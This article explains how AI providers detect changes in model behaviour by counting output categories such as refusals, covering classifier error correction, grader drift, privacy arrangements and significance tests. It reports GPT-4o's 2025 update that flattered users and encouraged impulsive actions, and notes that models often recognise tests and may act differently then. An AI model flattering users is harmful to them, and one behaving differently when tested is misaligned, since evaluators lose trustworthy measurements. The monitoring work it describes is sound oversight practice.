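# Detecting changes in AI model behaviour from counts of output categories

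## Counting what a model does instead of reading conversations

A company that runs an AI assistant needs to know whether the assistant still behaves as it did last week. It can sort every response into one of a few categories, such as "refused" or "answered", and track each category's share from day to day and across model versions. The company can compare the counts without keeping a copy of the conversations.

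Suppose a user asks how many painkillers are safe to take at once, and the model replies that it cannot give medical advice. A classifier, which may be a simple rule or another AI model, labels the response "refused". The monitoring system adds one to Monday's count of refusals for that model version and does not use the text again. By midnight, Monday's record consists of three numbers: 3,000 refusals, 90,000 answers and 7,000 tool calls (requests from the model to an outside program, such as a web search). On Tuesday the record shows 4,200 refusals, again out of 100,000 responses, so something has changed, but the totals are not enough to identify what.

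An *output category* is one of a fixed set of labels that describe what a response did. The *category rate* is the fraction of responses in a period that fall into that category; here, the refusal rate rose from 3.0% to 4.2%. A *model version* is the specific trained model that produced the responses, whatever name or date the provider gives it. *Behavioural drift* is a change, over time or between versions, in how a model responds to the same kind of request. The requests have to be of the same kind because a category rate can also change when the model doesn't. Splitting the traffic into *segments*, groups that the provider counts separately by language, task or product setting, shows how this happens. The two Tuesdays below both have 4,200 refusals.

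| Segment | Refusals on Monday | Tuesday, if the requests changed | Tuesday, if the model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 800 of 80,000 (1%) | 680 of 68,000 (1%) | 800 of 80,000 (1%) |
| Medical requests | 2,200 of 20,000 (11%) | 3,520 of 32,000 (11%) | 3,400 of 20,000 (17%) |
| All requests | 3,000 of 100,000 (3.0%) | 4,200 of 100,000 (4.2%) | 4,200 of 100,000 (4.2%) |

A *mix effect* is the part of a change in a category rate that comes from different users or different requests. The whole rise is a mix effect if more people asked medical questions and the model treated each kind of request as before. A *model effect* is the part that comes from the model responding differently to the same requests, as when the requests stay the same and the model becomes more cautious. Real changes usually combine the two. Counting by segment separates them here only because the example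 assumes that Tuesday's medical questions resemble Monday's. If Tuesday's questions had been riskier, a rise from 11% to 17% among medical questions could also be a mix effect.

### Why a provider would want the counts

Models in public use change often, and sometimes in ways their makers did not intend. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, in the year after its launch in May 2024. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's pre-release tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. A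 daily count of sycophantic answers might have exposed the problem sooner, but only if sycophancy was already one of the categories, and OpenAI could have overlooked it there as it did in the tests.

Behaviour can also change while the model version stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, affecting about 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Users complained of worse answers, but the company's evaluations did not pick up the problem, partly because Claude can often make a single error and still finish the task well. Internal privacy controls also limit when engineers may read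 conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so they could not simply look at the bad ones.

Anthropic had a similar experience in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three product changes and says the API, which outside developers use to reach the models directly, was unaffected. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they used. A record of only the model's name and the date would make such changes hard to tell apart. Suppose a fault doubles the refusal rate from 3% to 6% in only 0.8% of traffic. The overall rate then rises from 3.0% to 3.024%,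 too small a change to notice easily, while a separate count for the faulty servers shows the full doubling. A useful record therefore includes the product, server type and software configuration alongside the model version.

Better tests before release would catch some of this, but a fixed test set covers a small and unrepresentative part of what users do. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft compared a hand-made set of test requests for creating Excel files with a week of real traffic in the company's office software. The hand-made set scored 0.284 on a scale where 0 means no closer to real traffic than a random reshuffle and 1 means an identical distribution. When they tested the Excel assistant on synthetic requests that matched real traffic, its accuracy grade dropped from 4.29 to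 3.71 on a five-point scale, so the hand-made set had overstated its accuracy.

Models can also often recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified almost 100% of the conversations in traditional test sets as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. The study's 20 categories of undesired behaviour, which include lying about tools and producing disallowed sexual content, are an example of a working list of output categories. Live counts avoid the problems of coverage and recognition because they come from actual use, but they are poor at detecting rare events. A failure that occurs once in ten million responses would turn up about once in a hundred days in the example above, so a provider worried about such failures has to look for them with targeted tests.

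### Three meanings of "without reading user content"

The last reason to count is privacy, and descriptions of these systems are less exact about it than about the other reasons. When a company says it monitors its model without reading user content, it may mean any of three arrangements, and it promises users something different in each.

Under the strictest arrangement, the provider uses *system records only*. The serving software already records whether a response ended in a tool call, how long it was and whether an error cut it short, and the provider counts those fields. The nearest published example is a small part of the Microsoft system. Of the 21 properties that Levit and colleagues record for each interaction, four need no AI model: the number of characters, the number of words, the language and the types of file the user refers to. All four describe the request, so they would reveal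 a mix effect more readily than a change in the model. The provider can promise the user that no system interprets the meaning of the conversation, though some program still has to process the text to count its words or identify its language. The provider also loses a great deal of information, because a refusal in ordinary prose leaves much the same system record as a short answer.

More commonly, *a machine reads the text and people see only aggregates*, meaning counts or rates over many conversations. The Microsoft system records its other 17 properties this way. An AI model inside the protected production environment reads each interaction and fills in a form with labels such as intent, tone and expected output. Researchers studying what people do with ChatGPT used a similar method, running AI classifiers over about 1.1 million conversations stripped of personal identifiers. The HBS AI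 Institute at Harvard quotes them as saying that no one on the team ever saw the content of a message.

The promise is that no employee or researcher will read the conversation for this purpose, though software may process it. This depends on the provider's internal rules, which users cannot check, and the provider may still keep the text and use it for something else. For instance, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) summarises conversations in bulk and groups them by topic, and staff who enforce usage rules can go from those groups to reviewing individual accounts. Providers also sometimes store records of individual interactions, not just aggregates. In the Microsoft system, the form for each interaction leaves the live environment as a separate record without verbatim text, and the daily totals are calculated afterwards.

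Google has built a version in which a machine reads the text inside hardware that the operator cannot inspect. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service releases the decryption key only to those programs. Both the key service and the programs run in a trusted execution environment, which is sealed computer hardware whose software outsiders can verify. There an AI model assigns the transcript a topic, such as "business meeting" or "reminder". Another program totals the topics and adds enough random noise to limit how much any one contribution can affect the result, a technique called differential privacy. Google receives only the noisy totals. The topics describe what users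 record, but Lagzdin and Ramage note that the same setup can hold a model that grades the app's AI-written summaries, in which case it would monitor model behaviour.

This is the strongest of the promises, because it binds the operator as well as its staff, and outsiders can compare the published code with the code that runs. But in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) assume that the chip maker does not collude with the operator, and they concede that the system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data or the time a program takes to run. The two Google accounts also differ on what the noise protects. Lagzdin and Ramage describe a guarantee for each user, while Cheu and colleagues define the protected unit as a single upload from a device, which protects someone who uploads many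 transcripts less. The guarantee limits what the totals can reveal about one contribution but not what the operator may ask about everybody, so Google can change the question it puts to the classifying model as often as it likes.

Some of these systems also use data only from users who have consented. Google draws on Recorder users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, and OpenAI's 2026 study used only conversations from people who allow their data to improve its models. These users may ask for different things than other users, so the counts may not represent everyone.

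### Origins in credit scoring and machine-learning operations

Banks were watching the distribution of a model's predictions long before chatbots existed, because they could not wait for the truth. A credit scorecard predicts the probability that a customer will default, which usually means missing three payments within twelve months, so a bank learns whether the predictions were right only when the year is over. In the meantime, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, it checks whether current customers still resemble those for whom it built the scorecard. It can compare their attributes, such as income, or the groups into which the scorecard sorts them by predicted risk. The most widely used measure is the population stability index,

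$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (P_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j},$$

where $q_j$ is the share of customers in group $j$ when the bank built the model and $P_j$ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. Statisticians have criticised the rule for ignoring the sample size and the number of groups, and the index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period and not in the other.

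The thresholds also work badly for rare categories. For the refusals in the opening example, with all other outputs in a single group, the index is $0.012 \ln(0.042/0.030) - 0.012 \ln(0.958/0.970)$, or about 0.004. Anyone applying a bank's rule would call the population stable on a day when the refusal rate rose by 40%.

Software engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues gave similar advice in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, based on experience at Google. They recommended comparing the distribution of predicted labels with that of observed labels, which they called "a surprisingly useful diagnostic". They also suggested breaking the comparison down by various dimensions to locate faults quickly, and adding automated alerts.

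Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, supplied a theory for cases where the true labels are missing. They imagine a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, and then in January it flags 5%. The model has not changed, so the patients must have. Their argument starts from the identity

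$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y \mid y)\, q(y).$$

Here $q(\hat y)$ is how often the model makes a certain prediction in the new data, $q(y)$ is how often each true condition occurs there, and $p(\hat y \mid y)$ is the chance of that prediction for a patient with that condition. This last term stays fixed if sick patients and healthy patients each look the same on an X-ray as they did before. If it does stay fixed, and the model's predictions distinguish the conditions at least somewhat (formally, the matrix of its correct and mistaken predictions is invertible), then the frequencies of the predictions change exactly when the frequencies of the true conditions change. The shift can therefore be detected even if the model is inaccurate and nobody has diagnosed the new patients.

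How well this works in practice depends on how much of the model's output the method keeps. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, altered two standard image collections in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating pictures or removing part of a class, and compared methods of detecting the change. Testing the full set of probabilities that a classifier gave to each class worked best overall, detecting 79% of changes with 10,000 images. Counting only the class it chose, which is the closest equivalent to counting output categories, detected 57%, fewer than a test on the raw pixels (72%). With 100 images, the count detected 22%. A count discards the classifier's confidence in each label, so it cannot detect a shift that leaves the labels unchanged.

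Counting is harder with language models. A program can directly tally the numbers or classes that a scorecard or an X-ray model produces, but a language model produces free text, and Lagzdin and Ramage observe that ordinary counting is insufficient for such data until it has been classified. The classifier makes errors of its own, which affect the counts. In credit scoring, if a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit record, every customer gains an extra enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that stability measures cannot distinguish this from a real change in the population. Likewise, a provider that replaces its classifier or changes the classifier's instructions can shift its measured refusal rate even if the model's behaviour stays the same.

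The older methods also detect a different effect. In the pneumonia example, the model is fixed, so any change in its predictions must be a mix effect, caused by a change in the patients. A language-model provider mostly wants to detect the model effect, but the model, the software around it and the users may all be changing at once.

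## Choosing output categories and assigning them automatically

A provider has to choose what to count and how to label each response before it can investigate why a count changed. Some labels need only a field that the serving software already fills in, while others need an AI model to read the whole conversation. Categories that depend more on meaning require a machine to interpret more text, which leaves more room for mistakes.

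### Fields the system already records

Each response that Claude returns to an outside developer includes a stop reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values. OpenAI's developer reference page *Chat* and Google's cloud documentation describe similar fields. The main values correspond roughly as follows.

| Why the response ended | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
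| The model finished | `end_turn` | `stop` | `STOP` |
| It reached a length limit | `max_tokens` | `length` | `MAX_TOKENS` |
| It called a tool | `tool_use` | `tool_calls` | `UNEXPECTED_TOOL_CALL`, for invalid calls |
| A safety filter stopped it | `refusal` | `content_filter` | `SAFETY`, `BLOCKLIST` and others |

Fields that record events such as reaching the length limit or making an invalid tool call are very easy to count. Most are also exact, since there is no ambiguity about whether, for example, a response reached the length limit. A jump in invalid tool calls suggests that something has broken, whatever the conversations were about.

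The refusal field is harder to interpret because it records only some refusals. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a request to Claude can fail in three ways. Safety classifiers, which screen the text while Claude is producing it, can stop the response and set the refusal value. The interface can reject an input with an error code, for example after a copyright check. Claude can also decline in its own words, which are returned as ordinary text. The model in the earlier painkiller example wrote its own refusal, so a count of this field would miss it.

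The refusal field therefore reflects the safety classifiers' behaviour more than the model's. If Anthropic made those classifiers stricter, the refusal count would rise even if Claude stayed the same. The classifiers also interpret the conversation, so a provider that counts their decisions cannot promise that no system analyses the meaning of conversations, even if it would run the classifiers anyway.

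Refusals can also be missing from the stop-reason field. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes an option that passes a refused request to another Claude model within the same call. If the second model answers, the response ends with the normal stop reason, and the refusal appears only in the attached details. For about an hour afterwards, the system may send later requests in that conversation straight to the second model, so the first cannot refuse them. If many developers switched this option on, a simple count of refusals would fall while the safety classifiers stayed just as strict. To avoid this error, the provider would have to count every attempt and record which model made it.

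### Word matches, rules and AI graders

A program has to examine the text to find refusals that a model writes itself. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I can't help". *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat people who defend computer systems, counted a response as a refusal if it matched any pattern for statements of inability, references to policy, ethical disclaimers or warnings about misuse. When three of the authors labelled 200 responses by hand, the program's label matched the majority's for 80% of them, and the program labelled more responses as refusals than the authors did. Responses that decline one detail and answer everything else could cause this overcounting.

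A word search is useful for monitoring because it always gives the same text the same label, and anyone can inspect the list of search terms. But the result depends on how the model phrases its refusals. If a new version replaced "I can't help with that" with "Let's look at something safer", the measured refusal rate would fall even if the model declined the same requests.

Rules can combine system fields with simple checks of the text. For instance, a rule that counted Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions would have picked up one of Anthropic's 2025 bugs. But rules find only what their authors anticipated. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check marked a conversation as failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed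 rules. The check found no failures in 220 simulated conversations, while an AI grader noted a suspected bug in 125 of them.

An AI grader receives a response, usually with the surrounding conversation, and instructions for choosing a category. It can recognise indirect phrasing, and it is the only practical choice for categories such as deception or sycophancy. A smaller classifier trained for one task is cheaper to run, but *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that freely available refusal classifiers were trained on generic data and may not recognise how a particular application declines requests.

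Even a capable grader is limited by the categories it can choose from. The grader that Zhang and colleagues studied had only three, which covered understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems, and half of them, including losing track of the customer's cart and mishandling allergies, fit none of these categories. In 114 cases the grader's written notes described a fault in the cart or the order confirmation step, but it scored 113 of these as failures of brand voice, so anyone watching the counts would have concluded that the agent had a problem with its tone.

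The provider must also decide whether to label single responses or whole conversations. Many of the faults in the ordering agent were visible only across several turns, as when a customer said "confirm my order" about a proposal made three turns earlier. A grader that judges each response separately would miss these. Whole conversations give the grader more context, but they vary in length, and a longer one has more chances to contain a fault. The share of faulty conversations might therefore rise only because people were having longer ones.

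### Drawing up the list

If each response belongs to exactly one category, the shares add up to 100% and the provider can compare the whole distribution at once. The provider then needs a rule for mixed cases, such as counting a response as a refusal if it calls a tool and then declines to use the result. If categories must overlap, the provider needs a separate yes-or-no count for each. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.03% suggest emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some messages show more than one, so adding the three figures would overstate the share of messages affected.

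The definitions also have to stay the same. Anthropic attaches a policy area to many of its classifiers' refusals. Its billing guide for Claude Fable 5 lists cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The current documentation adds help with building competing AI models, and a general category for other harms. In a chart of refusals by area, the new categories would rise from zero on the day Anthropic introduced them. Some of those refusals might previously have had no named area, so the chart could show a large change even if the classifiers were refusing the same requests as before. A permanent "other" category helps because the provider can split it later without changing the rest of the list. Growth in that category is also a sign that the list is out of date.

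There are two reasons to fix the list in advance. Someone who chooses categories after looking at the data can nearly always find one whose count changed, and a provider that has deleted its old conversations cannot count a behaviour it thinks of later. A long list, like OpenAI's 20 categories of undesired behaviour, makes an omission less likely, but narrow categories tend to be rare and hard to define. Even experts may disagree about them. OpenAI reports that the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's responses to people in distress agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

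### How classifier errors distort the counts

Two numbers describe a classifier's errors for a single category. *Sensitivity*, $s$, is the fraction of responses truly in the category that the classifier puts there. The *false-positive rate*, $f$, is the fraction of all other responses that it puts there by mistake. If the true category rate is $\theta$, the observed rate is

$$p = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

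Suppose a grader flags deceptive responses with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate, which would be very good. The table shows what it flags in a million responses before and after the rate of deception doubles.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses | 100 (0.01%) | 200 (0.02%) |
| Correctly flagged | 90 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Observed rate | 0.109% | 0.118% |

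The behaviour has doubled, but the observed rate has risen by only 8%, because more than nine in ten of the responses flagged before the change were harmless. OpenAI compares its own problem to medical screening. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

These errors do less damage to drift detection than the table suggests, provided they stay constant. The difference between two observed rates is then $(s-f)$ times the difference between the true rates, because the false positives cancel out. A classifier with constant errors therefore cannot create a change in the observed rate when the true rate is steady, but it shrinks real changes and makes them harder to distinguish from chance. Even a small change in the errors can look like drift. If the false-positive rate in the example rose from 0.10% to 0.11%, the observed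 rate would reach 0.119%, slightly more than if deception had doubled instead.

To recover the true rate, the provider can solve the equation for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders, with $s$ and $f$ estimated from a human-labelled sample. In the example, the estimator turns 0.109% back into 0.01%.

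When a category is rare, the accuracy of the corrected rate depends almost entirely on how well the provider knows $f$. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless responses and find that the grader wrongly flagged 10. The best estimate of $f$ is 0.1%, but anything from about 0.05% to 0.18% is plausible. At the lower value the corrected rate is 0.066%, more than six times the true rate, and at the upper value it is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples from which to estimate false positives for a set of films, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, estimated a false-positive rate of 3.2% and reported zero whenever the observed rate was lower than that. Such a zero means that the category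 was too rare to measure, not that it was absent.

The correction cannot help if the classifier flags nothing. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the true rate is. For example, the automatic check found no failures in 100 of the ordering agent's conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

Labelling a sample also reduces privacy, because somebody has to read the conversations. A provider that promises people will see only aggregates would have to use synthetic conversations or those of users who agreed to a review, and the grader may make different mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. Error rates also vary by category. Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output only in the three policy areas where it had measured few false positives as of September 2026. Cybersecurity is not one of them. A provider therefore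 needs separate error estimates, and enough labelled examples, for every category whose count it wants to correct.

### Keeping the grader fixed

Counts can jump sharply when a provider replaces its grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) used two successive versions of the same model, Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2, to score the same research proposals. The newer version gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Changing the grader's instructions can also affect scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulated an unannounced grader change by keeping the same model but telling it to penalise every error and choose the lower score when in doubt.

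Providers therefore need to freeze the whole grader, including the exact model version, the instructions and the category definitions. They should also check that it has stayed frozen, particularly if another company hosts it. *LLM Judges as Raters* recommends having the grader rescore a fixed set of examples at regular intervals. The responses in the set never change, so any change in their labels must come from the grader. A set of just 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts in that study, but a set this small would reveal little about a category that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

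But no grader can be kept unchanged forever. During the same study, one model version became unavailable when its provider restricted access to older models. The cleanest solution is to run the new grader over the old conversations and recalculate the whole history, but the provider must still have the text. Deleting conversations quickly protects users but makes this impossible. In Microsoft's system, for example, only the completed form for each interaction leaves the live environment, and nobody can relabel an interaction from its old labels alone. The alternative is to run both graders on the same live traffic for a few weeks, measure how their counts differ and start a new series from there. If the old grader is already gone, the provider cannot tell how much of a change in the counts came from the switch.

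A frozen grader's error rates can still change, because a new model version may write in a style that the grader judges less accurately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology exam questions. The grader, Mistral Large, distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well for Qwen ($s - f = 0.38$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) but hardly at all for Gemma (0.09). Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the grader's raw judgements put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models widened this false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

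Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The best method, PPI++, starts from human labels of the model's own responses and uses the grader's judgements only to refine them. It got the direction right but overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at about 15 points. Two versions of one model will probably be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, which come from different companies. Still, the case shows that a provider cannot assume error rates measured on the old version apply to the new one. The provider has to label a fresh sample from each version, which again means somebody has to read real responses or a substitute for them.

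### Microsoft's ProxyDrift

The Microsoft system mentioned earlier, ProxyDrift, is one of the most detailed published examples of automatic labelling at scale. It fills in its form of 21 properties, or *dimensions*, after each session in an office-software assistant with hundreds of millions of users. A dimension may allow one value or several. The dimension for the user's intent has 25 possible values, such as "summarization" and "troubleshooting". Each label has a confidence score from 0 to 5, where 0 means that the classifier could not decide. If the form breaks the rules, the software sends the classifier a description of the error and gives it up to ten attempts to correct it.

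Once a day, another program adds up the forms for each product setting. It counts how often each value occurs and how often each pair of values occurs together. Microsoft then compares these counts with a set of test requests, one dimension at a time, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. A raw distance is hard to interpret, so Levit and colleagues compare it with chance. They shuffle the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and calculate

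$$\text{alignment} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{actual distance}}{\text{average distance after shuffling}}\right).$$

If the actual distance is 0.1 and the shuffled distances average 0.5, the alignment is 0.8. The overall score is an average weighted by how much experts decide each dimension matters, with less weight on dimensions that largely repeat others. The team calls a score of at least two-thirds good and a score below one-third bad.

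On this scale, the hand-made set of Excel requests scored only 0.284, while a synthetic set of about 1,000 completed forms scored 0.917. The team generated the synthetic set with a statistical model that preserves the strongest links between pairs of dimensions, so it rarely combines, say, a legal document with a casual tone. A set generated by a simpler method that ignored those links scored 0.897. Both synthetic sets were bound to score well because the team generated them from the same traffic counts it used to judge them, so the low score of the hand-made set is more informative.

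The alignment score suits its purpose of finding large mismatches between test requests and real traffic, but it would be poor at detecting changes in rare outputs. In the earlier example, where refusals rise from 3.0% to 4.2% and all other outputs form one group, the score is about 0.94, well within the "good" range.

Levit and colleagues used a round-trip test to find out whether the classifier applies its labels consistently. They took 450 completed forms and had an AI model write three requests to fit each one. The classifier then labelled the new requests, and the team measured how far the new forms were from the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was 0.282, and 31 of the 450 forms failed to complete the process. The classifier repeatedly confused the same values. The team merged values that were too similar, split broad ones, dropped some dimensions and rewrote the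 definitions. The average distance then fell to 0.158 and the number of failures to two, but rarer emotions such as curiosity and uncertainty still tended to come back as "neutral".

The test needs no human labels or user text, so it suits settings with strict privacy rules. But it measures consistency rather than accuracy. If the model that writes the requests and the classifier that labels them misapply a definition in the same way, the classifier reproduces the original form even though the label is wrong.

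ProxyDrift also measures little of the assistant's behaviour directly. Almost all of its dimensions describe the request: what the user wants, in what tone, on what subject and in which language. Even "output length" means the length the user seems to expect. If the assistant began refusing twice as many requests tomorrow, ProxyDrift would have no field in which to record it. A shift in these counts is therefore mainly evidence of a mix effect. The counts may show a model effect indirectly, since a worse model might well produce more frustrated follow-ups, and people who sent frustrated requests gave far more thumbs-down ratings than average. Levit and colleagues leave extending the labels to the documents that the assistant generates for future work.

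## Testing whether category frequencies have changed

The number of refusals usually differs from one week to the next, even when the model, its users and the grader stay the same. A provider therefore has to check whether a change is larger than chance would produce before looking for its cause.

### The two standard tests

Suppose the old version of a model refuses 20,000 of 1,000,000 requests and the new version refuses 20,600 of 1,000,000, so that the refusal rate rises from 2.00% to 2.06%. The *null hypothesis* is that both versions have the same true refusal rate and the difference is due to chance. The *two-proportion z-test* divides the observed difference by its standard error, which is the typical size of such differences if the null hypothesis is true. Penn State's *Lesson 9* derives the formula:

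$$z = \frac{\hat p_2 - \hat p_1}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_2$ are the two observed rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of responses, and $\hat p$ is the rate in both samples combined. In the example, the combined rate is 2.03%, the standard error is 0.020 percentage points, and $z$ is about 3.0.

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of a value at least this far from zero, in either direction, is about 0.003. This probability is the *p-value*. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a $z$ above 1.96 or below −1.96. A provider that uses this threshold will get a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons between identical versions, on average. The p-value is not the probability that the model is unchanged, which also depends on how likely a change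 was beforehand. A p-value of 0.003 is therefore more convincing evidence of a change the day after a release, when changes are more likely, than on a day when no release is expected.

*Pearson's chi-squared test* extends the comparison to any number of categories:

$$X^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of responses from version $i$ in category $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected under the null hypothesis, which is the version's total number of responses multiplied by the category's share of responses from all versions combined. In the example, the expected number of refusals is 20,300 for each version, and $X^2$ is 9.05, which equals $z^2$. With two versions and $K$ categories, the provider compares $X^2$ with a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, because any $K-1$ of the shares determine the last one. The 5% threshold is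 3.84 for two categories and 7.81 for four.

The test can also compare several versions at once. *Do all the processes have the same proportion of defectives?*, from the US standards agency NIST, applies it to five lots of electronic diodes. Samples of 300 from each lot contain 36, 46, 42, 63 and 38 defective diodes, compared with 45 expected in each under the null hypothesis. $X^2$ is 12.1, above the threshold of 9.49 for four degrees of freedom. Identifying the bad lot requires looking at the individual terms of the sum, where the lot with 63 defective diodes contributes about 8.5 of the 12.1.

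### Statistical significance and importance

The rise from 2.00% to 2.06% is statistically significant, but it amounts to 600 extra refusals in a million responses. Most providers would probably ignore 600 extra unnecessary medical disclaimers, but not 600 extra responses containing instructions for self-harm. Statistical significance cannot settle whether a change matters, because it depends on the amount of traffic as well as the size of the change. With 100,000 responses per version, the same two rates would give a $z$ of only 0.95.

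Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from banking. If half of a bank's 100,000 customers were men when it built a scorecard and 50.5% are men now, a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%, though few bankers would rebuild the scorecard because of this change. They suggest dividing the change in the share by $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is the old share, to get an effect size that does not depend on the number of customers. Here the effect size is 0.01, and by a common convention only values above 0.3 matter in practice.

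That convention is dangerous for monitoring a model. If deceptive responses rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the effect size is also 0.01. This doubling would count as no more important than a rise of half a percentage point in the share of men among a bank's customers.

A better approach is to decide in advance how large a change in each category would matter, and then test whether the change exceeds that limit. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, propose a limit on the largest relative change in any category:

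$$T = \max_j \frac{|P_j-q_j|}{q_j}$$

Here $q_j$ is the old share and $P_j$ the new one. The rise from 2.00% to 2.06% gives a $T$ of 3%, and a doubling of deception gives 100%. The alarm level has to be somewhat above the limit to allow for chance. In their example with ten equal groups, six of which matter to the lender, a limit of 20% requires an alarm level of 22.3% for 100,000 customers and 43.0% for 1,000. Rare categories would need an even higher level, because a category with ten cases one week can easily have 13 the next.

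Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, set the limit in percentage points instead. Their test has three outcomes: keep the model, watch it more closely or rebuild it. However, they suggest basing the limit on the standard error, so it shrinks as the number of responses grows. With a million responses and a refusal rate of 2%, the setting in their banking examples would allow a shift of only about 0.01 percentage points, so trivial changes could again be statistically significant. An AI provider would do better to base the limit on the harm a change could cause.

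A confidence interval lets the provider check both significance and importance. In the refusal example, the 95% interval for the rise runs from 0.021 to 0.099 percentage points. If the provider had decided that a rise of less than 0.1 points was harmless, it could conclude that refusals had probably risen, but not by enough to matter.

### Responses from the same user

Both tests assume that the responses are independent, which is rarely true. Someone writing a violent novel may receive 20 refusals in an afternoon, and a user may rephrase a refused request and try again. Twenty responses to one person therefore provide less information about the refusal rate than one response to each of 20 people.

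Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If every user receives $m$ responses, it is

$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two responses to the same user. It is 0 if one response gives no information about the other and 1 if each user's responses are either all refusals or all something else.

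With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, so each million responses carries as much information as about 345,000 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.9}$, or about 1.7. This reduces $z$ from 3.0 to about 1.8 and raises the p-value to 0.08, so the change is no longer significant. The confidence interval now runs from −0.007 to 0.127 percentage points, so the provider can no longer rule out a rise above its limit of 0.1.

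Heavy users make the loss worse. If half the users receive one response and the other half receive 39, the average is still 20, but the design effect rises to 4.7 and $z$ falls to 1.4. Traffic from outside developers can be far more concentrated. Suppose 100 applications each send 10,000 similar requests, again with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is then about 1,000, so the million responses give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

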